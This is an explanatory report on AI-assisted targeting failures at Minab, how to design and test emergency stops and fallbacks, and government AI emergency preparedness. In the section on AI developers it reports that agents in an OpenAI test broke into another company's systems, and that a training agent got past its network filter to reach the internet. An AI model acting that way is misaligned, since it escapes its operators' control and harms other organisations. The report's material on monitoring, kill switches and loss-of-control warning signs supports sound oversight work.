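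The same investigation found that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site. It did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. (Erfan's headline goes further than the text, which lists reliance on AI as one of three failures.)

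Some of these claims are better supported than others. Several news organisations, each citing its own sources, reported that the strike relied on outdated data, and the satellite images are consistent with that. The 2019 note also appears in more than one investigation. The claim about bypassed warnings comes from CNN's sources, and other outlets only repeat CNN's reporting. The expectation about Maven comes from Bloomberg's sources. Both claims are plausible, but no public document supports either. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence used to select a target.

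### Human error or reliance on AI

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers blamed the people who had built the target lists. AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site that planners had probably listed long before. Albergotti wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Officials also told The New York Times that human error was to blame rather than new technology.

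History supports them up to a point. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was actually the Chinese embassy, and the American airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Long before Maven existed, an old database and one office's misplaced trust in another were enough to cause such a strike.

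An outdated database entry does harm only when somebody uses it. If 2% of the entries in a database are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit two wrong ones, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit 20, unless its checking grows at the same rate. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify a failure it did not create. A Guardian essay, quoted in XUNICEF News and Views' *Following up on bombing of Al Minab* (2026), blames the people who failed to update the database and others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

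Later reports about the warnings and about what staff expected of Maven weaken the defence of the software's role in Albergotti's article. He suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but if CNN's sources are right, an alert had given their commanders a reason. AI may have been able to find the school on the internet, but Maven did not do so before the strike, and some of the staff apparently thought it was checking for such problems.

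If Bloomberg's account is correct, that expectation is a case of automation bias, specifically an error of omission. The bypassed warnings are nearly the reverse, since the software was right and people went ahead anyway. It isn't clear whether the platform that gave the warnings was part of Maven. An alert about age could also have appeared while Maven failed to detect that the contents were wrong. Staff may therefore have relied on the software for a check it wasn't doing, while commanders bypassed the warnings it gave.

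"Human error" therefore describes fairly well how the wrong entry arose, but does little to explain why it was still uncorrected when the missiles were launched. The pace of the campaign probably mattered more than any single program, because it left little time to act on a warning, even for people who believed it. Maven helped make that pace possible, but commanders chose it. It is still unknown whether any reviewer skipped a check because of Maven, though the inquiry's interviews might settle that.

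### What the military changed

*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian life near a target, and it has tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

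These changes address the right faults. The procedural change is the most valuable, because it should apply even when the software misses something. The software changes in effect add a second machine, and their value depends on unpublished figures, such as how many known schools Maven flags in a test and how many barracks it flags by mistake. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm, despite earlier hopes that AI would protect civilians.

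The new features may also make the old mistake more likely. Before the strike, staff expected Maven to flag bad data, though they had no good reason to. Now they have a reason, so they may look even less carefully at data it doesn't flag. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and an analyst agrees, somebody must change the entry by hand. Otherwise, the next planner may start from the same wrong label, much as happened after the analyst's note in 2019.

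### A checking procedure

The failures at Minab suggest a five-step procedure that other institutions can also use. The example here is software that recommends an evacuation route during a flood.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date the evidence | A reviewer finds the oldest fact on which the recommendation depends | The river reading is 40 minutes old, and the limit is 15 |
| Use an independent source | The reviewer confirms the main fact without the machine's data | A patrol car reports the water level at the bridge |
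| Look for disqualifying facts | The reviewer searches for anything that would make the recommendation wrong | The route passes through a tunnel that closed last week |
| Answer any dissent | The reviewer checks for objections and gets an answer to each | A road engineer has reported cracks in the bridge |
| Approve or delay | A named person decides, and may wait | The duty officer holds the order for ten minutes and calls the engineer |

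Evidence is as old as the last time somebody observed the fact, but a database may show only when somebody last opened the file. Staff had reviewed the Minab building repeatedly, so a recent review date could have made a years-old observation look fresh. Planners should set an age limit for each kind of evidence before the crisis. The software should block a recommendation that relies on evidence past its limit rather than display a warning, because busy people can click past a warning. A senior officer may sometimes need to lift the block, but should do so one case at a time, with their name on record.

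At Minab, a new satellite image or a person who had seen the street would have been an independent source, but a second database that had copied the first one's label would not, however official it looked. If there is no independent source, the approver should be told so instead of being shown a confidence score.

Searching for facts that would rule out a strike can reveal what a search for confirmation misses. A reviewer who asks only whether a building belongs to a naval base may find the expected walls and vehicles and not look for a playground. Software can do much of the search for disqualifying facts, starting with public maps, business listings and the no-strike list. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the strike is acceptable, because many schools have no listing and the no-strike list was out of date. An enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real depot, so a match should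 send the case to a person rather than cancel the strike automatically.

Objections have to reach the person who approves the recommendation. The analyst's 2019 note went seven years without reaching that person, and aboard the Vincennes in 1988 an officer's warning about a commercial flight drew only a raised hand. An objection should be attached to the target or road in the system where people approve it, and approval should stay blocked until someone has written an answer. Filing an objection should take about a minute. Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon the right questions in July: what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns, and what happens to a target after they do (Kaine, 2026). Some objections will be mistaken, and a unit that receives hundreds a day will need somebody to sort them, but that is a smaller problem than receiving none.

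The approver should be one named person with the power to delay, which is the part of the job most likely to be missing. A three-star commander normally approves targets for American strikes, but two weeks after the school was hit, it was still unclear who had approved it as a target. An approver who can accept or reject a list of targets but not delay it will usually accept it when a superior is waiting. The law of war also supports delay. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) notes that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

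The time these steps take limits how many cases the unit can handle. If dating the evidence takes 2 minutes, the independent source 15, the search 10 and the objections 3, each case takes half an hour, and 20 reviewers can handle 480 cases a day. If the approver then spends 2 minutes on each case, approval takes 16 hours a day and needs at least two approvers on successive shifts. An institution that expects 1,000 cases a day has to change one of these numbers before the crisis begins, or accept that more than half of the cases will wait.

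How to handle cases still waiting for a check depends on which mistake is worse. An unchecked strike on a fixed site should not go ahead. An unchecked evacuation is harder to decide, because people may drown while a reviewer looks for a second source. If time runs out, the institution should use the evacuation routes it has rehearsed. Officials have to choose the default for each kind of decision in advance.

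A manager can see from ordinary logs whether the procedure is still working. Forty approvals in the same minute mean somebody is approving cases in bundles. A median review of three minutes, when the steps take thirty, means reviewers are skipping most of them. The logs should also show how often people lift the block on expired evidence and who has changed the system's settings since the crisis began. These logs don't measure how many errors get through, so a separate team should recheck a random sample of approved cases from scratch. If 10 wrong recommendations remain among 990 approved ones, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time, and a sample of 300 only about 3% of the time.

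## Stopping a system and working without it

If rechecks of approved cases turn up serious errors, an institution may have to switch the software off during the crisis. To do that, it needs a trigger set in advance, a person authorized to act on it, a technical means of stopping the software, a known time for the stop to take effect, and a fallback mode.

The trigger for stopping a system should be a number where possible, because tired people can argue for an hour about whether they have "serious concerns". Suppose a city rechecks a sample of 50 of its flood software's recommendations every hour and stops the software if three or more are wrong. If the software normally errs 1% of the time, this rule will stop it needlessly after about 1.4% of samples. If a broken river gauge raises the error rate to 10%, the first sample after that has an 89% chance of triggering a stop.

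The person authorized to stop the software must be on shift and able to act without asking permission. Managers also have to accept that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, since an officer who expects blame for one will wait until the fault is certain. The switch must still work when the software or its network has failed.

Planners should measure how long a stop takes from the first sign of trouble to the last harmful effect. Shutting down the software doesn't stop a driver it has already sent towards a flooded bridge, so somebody also has to withdraw the recommendations already issued.

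### Why a stop needs a fallback

Suppose faulty flood software would do 100 units of harm if left running, and stopping it would prevent all of that harm. In a city with no other way to choose evacuation routes, stopping the software would itself do 50 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 50% (50/100). In a city where staff can choose routes by hand, stopping it would do only 5 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 5%. An officer who puts the chance of a real fault at 20% would reasonably leave the software running in the first city and stop it in the second.

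Early alarms are usually doubtful, so the first city will seldom use its switch, even if the switch works well. Replacing a system quickly isn't a realistic alternative. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and was still moving classified work to other suppliers in September.

Stopping a system can also do much of the damage in an emergency. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked computers across the English health service. The National Audit Office (2017) found that more than 40 hospital trusts suffered disruption without being infected, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, and some staff coordinated over WhatsApp on their own phones. Switching off was probably sensible, since nobody knew how far the virus would spread, but the trusts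 had prepared little for the hours afterwards.

A fallback mode is nearly always slower than the software, so planners must decide in advance what to drop. If four dispatchers together handle 120 calls an hour with software but only 48 by hand, the other 72 callers will have to wait or get a standard answer. The city could reserve the dispatchers for calls about trapped people and direct everyone else to the evacuation routes it has rehearsed. It also needs printed maps and phone lists, because a fallback that runs on the same network may fail along with the software.

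### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Stock markets provide some of the best evidence on stopping automated systems, because regulators can reconstruct events there to the second. Trading programs act without waiting for approval, so people have even less time to catch a mistake than when they must approve a machine's recommendation first.

The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of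 the same size had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price of the E-Mini fell more than 5%.

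At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised, then began to recover. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though the market might have turned without it.

Trading in individual shares, meanwhile, was getting worse. Falling prices set off automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems. Each pause was prudent for the firm, which needed to check its data and risks. But these firms normally supplied most of the offers to buy, and some withdrew completely. Sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

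Specialists still disagree about how much the fund's sale mattered. The futures exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on it, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included fake orders that day. Whichever side is right, the exchange's pause applied to every E-Mini trader at once, while the firms paused one by one and left everyone else to trade without them. Agencies that share a flood model could create a similar problem if each disconnects at a different time and stops sending data to the rest.

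### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American trading firm that carried out orders for other brokers. Its losses show what can happen when an institution has warnings and skilled staff but no usable way to stop a system. The details come from the SEC's 2013 order against the firm.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

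From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Trading opened at 9:30. Power Peg no longer registered when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

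Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

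The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, which could have been used to trigger a shutdown, but exceeding it did not stop trading automatically. The seven-server mistake also suggests that it is better to stop the system first and diagnose the problem afterwards. This is easier to do if customers can send their business elsewhere for an hour.

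### How market-wide circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. During the Flash Crash, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell slightly less than that, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

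Since 2013 the rule has followed the S&P 500 and compares it with the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

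Nobody has to decide anything while prices are falling, and everyone knows when trading will resume. The exchanges also require major trading firms to take part in at least one industry-wide test each year. Few institutions that use decision-support systems rehearse stopping them with everyone who depends on them.

Economists worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early, which pushes the market towards one. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they near the threshold for a halt, and more likely to reach it.

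China's experience in January 2016 fits this. Its new stock-market circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, trading resumed after the first halt and the market reached the 7% threshold within minutes. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Because only two percentage points separated a pause from a full closure, traders had an obvious reason to sell quickly. But the market was already falling, and two days are too few to tell how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused.

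The American evidence is more favourable. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were reviewing their own mechanism, and nobody knows how the market would have moved without it, but the record is consistent with the breaker having worked.

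Stops on individual securities have caused more trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed 1,278 five-minute pauses on 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value the funds while some of those shares were not trading.

The lesson for other institutions is to set the threshold for a full stop well above the threshold for a partial one. If a city restricts its flood software after three errors and bans it after four, staff may rush through approvals between the third error and the fourth.

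### How far AI developers have got

AI developers began building comparable stops after July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

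OpenAI also adopted a rule that other institutions could copy. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the report is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore don't have to prove a breach before pausing. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

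A month later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the August rule called for a pause two hours before that.

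OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the safeguards that followed. Training now runs without internet access, and the company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

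A system called Control Room performs the halt. Each time a research job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system or a member of staff marks it as terminated, and the next request fails. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the delay can reach 35 seconds because the servers store permissions briefly before checking them again.

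According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop. In September the long delay came between the alert and the manual stop, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time. In August OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A doubtful case could therefore run for about an hour before the 35 seconds started. Knight lost its $460 million in less time than that. The automatic stop should be much quicker in clear cases, if it works this time.

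If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job under its control loses permission to continue. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits a research laboratory, where a false stop wastes money and a few days. An ambulance service would want the software that displays incoming calls to keep running in the same situation, unless its dispatchers could switch to paper at once.

An institution also has to decide when a stopped system may start again. Stock exchanges set a time, which makes sense because a halt mainly gives people time to think. Waiting 15 minutes doesn't fix a faulty program, so its restart should depend on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company presents full safety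 cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. A city can apply a simpler version by repeating the acceptance test on the cases that caused the stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

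Senator John Kennedy's rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, according to Stan, California's governor signed an order directing the state government to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models, with regular checks on whether it works. In late November Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted his bill passed before the new Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

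The two bills differ most on who decides. A company can act within seconds and knows its own system, but it loses money by stopping and may wait too long. A cabinet secretary wouldn't lose money, but would have to consult two other officials and would probably depend on the company for information. The Lieu–Moran power therefore looks more useful against a danger that builds over days than against one like Knight's. It could also be used when a company refuses to act. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would switch off or when it would be justified.

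The technical doubts are at least as serious. Large models run in many data centres, which engineers design so that no single failure can take the service down, and the developer may not control all of them. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. The government could order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but it could not easily find copies on private machines or abroad.

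These are good reasons not to rely on the bill for protection against a model that has already spread, but weaker reasons to reject it. Many institutions use models through the developer's own service, which the developer can shut down. Requiring developers to maintain and test that ability would be worthwhile even if they could not shut down some copies.

A government order to shut down a model would also affect users who had seen no fault in it. If a hundred cities chose evacuation routes with the same model, a federal order could remove it from all of them during a flood. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September worried about models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations, and a compulsory shutdown switch adds another way for that to happen. Any law requiring such a switch should also require developers to tell essential services how a shutdown would affect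 them, so that those services can prepare a fallback.

### Stopping a model, a service or a whole class

Stopping only as much of the system as is needed to remove the danger is usually best, because more of the institution's work can continue. Choosing what to stop requires some idea of where the fault lies.

| What stops | Example | Who can do it | Likely fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
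| One model | A city withdraws last week's update | The institution, if it kept the old version, or the supplier | The previous version | The old version may have the same fault |
| One service | A supplier closes its online routing service | The supplier, or each customer for itself | Another supplier or manual work | All of its customers need the fallback at once |
| A whole class | A government suspends all AI advice on evacuations | A public authority, with every user's cooperation | People and rehearsed plans | Good systems stop too, and nobody may have a full list of users |

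Stopping one model can affect more than one service, since rival suppliers may build on the same model. A city that keeps a second supplier as its fallback should ask which model that supplier's product uses.

A class of systems is easiest to stop when all its activity passes through a few points of control. Market-wide circuit breakers work because all listed shares trade under common rules, so a message to the exchanges and trading firms is enough. Software that advises officials has no such points of control. A ministry can switch off its own system in a minute, but an official can still ask a chatbot the same question on a private phone. The success of a ban on a class of advisory systems would therefore depend mostly on staff having another way to do the work.

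An institution can also stop just one function of a system. If the flood software's route advice is wrong but its river readings are sound, staff can hide the advice and keep the readings. Engineers must build this option in advance, because otherwise the duty officer has to either leave the wrong advice on display or lose the readings too.

### When the stop exists only on paper

An inspector could begin by asking the night shift who may stop the software. If the people on duty don't know, or would have to telephone a director who is asleep, the authority to stop it is written in the manual but can't be used in practice. A trigger for stopping the software is also useless if nobody measures it. Knight's unread emails show why an inspector should also check that alerts reach somebody who knows what to do about them.

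In many organisations, the drill records will show that staff turned the software off for only a few minutes. A drill that short confirms that the switch works but doesn't test the fallback. A better drill would keep the software off for a full shift, with the usual number of cases and without warning the staff. It should run in a quiet period, so that a poor result endangers nobody. If managers keep postponing the drill because the unit can't work without the software for a day, they should expect that nobody will turn it off in a crisis.

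Inspectors should also ask what happened to the last person who stopped the system over a false alarm. If that person was reprimanded, the whole shift will have learned to wait. If nobody has ever stopped the system, even by mistake, the threshold for stopping it may be too high or the staff may be too hesitant to act. Planting a fault in the next drill would help show which.

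## Declaring an AI emergency and settling who is in charge

An institution can stop only its own software, so if one fault reaches hospitals, banks and water companies on the same night, a government has to decide whether it faces an emergency and who will run the response. Software that only gives advice could cause such an emergency, for instance if a hundred cities followed the same faulty model during a flood. But most plans deal with AI agents that break into other people's systems, or with loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

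*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to work out what the American government would need in an AI emergency. The researchers invented three scenarios: a model escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign power steals a model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each one, they asked how officials would learn of the emergency and what they could do about it. Their ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, written triggers for emergency plans, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. Invented scenarios can expose gaps in preparation, but they can't show how likely any of the emergencies is, and Wasil and colleagues claim only that theirs are plausible.

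A full response has eight steps. The government detects a problem, confirms it, classifies its severity, declares an emergency, names a lead body, contains the danger, restores services and stands down. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order, because somebody often has to take the lead before anyone has confirmed the problem.

### Detecting and confirming a problem

The developer will usually be the first to know of an AI emergency, because it monitors its own models. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study commissioned by the British government, found that independent evaluators do little to validate what developers detect. Once a model is available for anyone to download, its developer may not see how people use or modify it. Somani and colleagues had no real loss of control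 to study, so their conclusions rest on experiments with models and on companies' published safety frameworks.

Intelligence agencies list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals the developer never intended, and a gradual drift in behaviour. With advice from a working group of specialists, they collected documented examples from experiments and products in use, and concluded that all seven signs have already appeared. The list gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary. It is less useful as an alarm, because a duty officer learns very little from one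 more example of deception if others already exist. She needs to know how many examples, or how serious an example, should prompt her to alert others.

Some governments now oblige developers to tell them about incidents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main deadlines:

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
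|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report early.

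These deadlines suit a regulator who wants to learn from an incident better than an officer who has to stop one. The Future Society, a policy organisation, writes that "reporting is not response". Someone with the power to act on a report must be on duty to read it at any hour. The organisation also points out that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

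Britain had no AI-specific law at the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, and left the details to later rules and a consultation. Ministers are also considering how to collect reports of near misses. That seems worth doing, because near misses are probably much more common than disasters, and an agency that handled one every month would also get regular practice.

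Confirming a report means finding out whether an AI system caused the trouble and whether a person is directing it. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have specialists who could do this, but they need the developer's logs, and the developer can refuse or delay. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that voluntary information sharing between companies and the federal government will probably be insufficient. CNAS based this on a review of the administration's AI Action Plan and the existing agencies, several months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

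The missing power is therefore the power to demand logs within an hour. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a clause in the British bill would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Enforcing that clause against a company in California in the middle of the night would be difficult.

Outside auditors might help. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire one each by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.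 The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

Wasil and colleagues had proposed a stronger measure, in which government inspectors with privileged access would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. An auditor hired by the company can still help in an emergency if the contract lets the auditor speak directly to officials. The published commitments don't include such a provision, but it would be easy to add.

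### Classifying severity

A severity level is useful only if reaching it triggers some action. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Others have since proposed or issued scales, but these measure different things.

Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents at generative AI services into four severity levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based mostly on how far the signs of trouble have spread from laboratories into ordinary use. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in use, several signs in a single case, evidence of concealment, and measurable harm.

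The July 2026 break-in shows how hard this scale would be to apply to a single event. An official could defend level 1, because the agents were taking part in a test, or level 4, because they harmed a real company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the levels for monitoring a risk over months, and they may work well for that. A duty officer needs a scale that depends on facts she can establish in the first hour, such as these:

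- Level 1: an AI system has acted outside its permissions, and the developer has stopped it.
- Level 2: it has reached another organisation's systems.
- Level 3: it has disrupted an essential service, or the developer can't stop it.
- Level 4: both.

None of these requires anyone to know why the system misbehaved. If a fact is in doubt, the officer can assume the worse answer and lower the level later, as long as the first actions at each level are easy to undo.

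### Declaring an emergency

In Britain, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets the government make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The act doesn't mention AI, but a failure of the water supply counts whatever caused it. The act is harder to use early, when officials have an alarming log file but the water supply still works. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a coming review of the act, which could address this problem.

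In September, however, the Cabinet Office rejected calls for a last-resort shutdown power, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. This argument is convincing when the danger comes from an attacker abroad, but less so when it comes from agents that a British company is running on British computers, because a domestic order could reach those.

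A government can act quickly without declaring an emergency. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to disable both models, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Export controls suited that case because the worry was about who could use the models. They would be much less suitable if the models were giving bad advice to American hospitals. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would cover more cases, but Congress has not passed it.

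Without a general power, officials have to look for an existing one that fits the incident, and they may spend the first hours taking legal advice. An agency can do some of that work beforehand by listing the law it would use for each of five or six plausible incidents. If no law covers one of them, the agency can ask the legislature for the missing power.

### Naming a lead body

Under British doctrine, the department responsible for a risk normally leads in an emergency. The Treasury, for example, leads when something disrupts critical financial services. The lead can change during an emergency. In a flood, the environment department runs the response and the communities department runs the recovery, according to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*.

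An AI incident can fall under several departments at once. If agents disrupt banks and water companies on the same day, the Treasury, the environment department and the department responsible for AI all have a claim to lead. *The Little Amber Book*, from the UK Government, gives the Cabinet Office the lead in crises that affect the whole system. That is a reasonable arrangement for the worst case, but it is less clear who leads when an incident starts small and might grow.

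In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament how it coordinates preparedness for loss of control of AI across departments. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's research and a £27 million fund for alignment work, but named neither a lead body nor a plan. A week earlier Jarvis (2026), answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, had said that the national risk register treats AI as a "chronic risk", a category for medium- and long-term challenges. The government had gone slightly further by October, when Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were looking at how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

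Australia organises its crisis plans by type of hazard and has none for AI. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the charity Good Ancestors, expect officials to fall back on the plan for cyber incidents, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. That plan covers events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, but a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon without affecting any of these. Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI plan, partly so that developers and data-centre operators meet the emergency managers before a crisis.

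China has been held up as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The guidelines for AI services also follow the four phases China uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, consider the preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped and say current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. China is ahead in recognising the hazard, but it is unknown whether its officials would handle an AI emergency better than those elsewhere.

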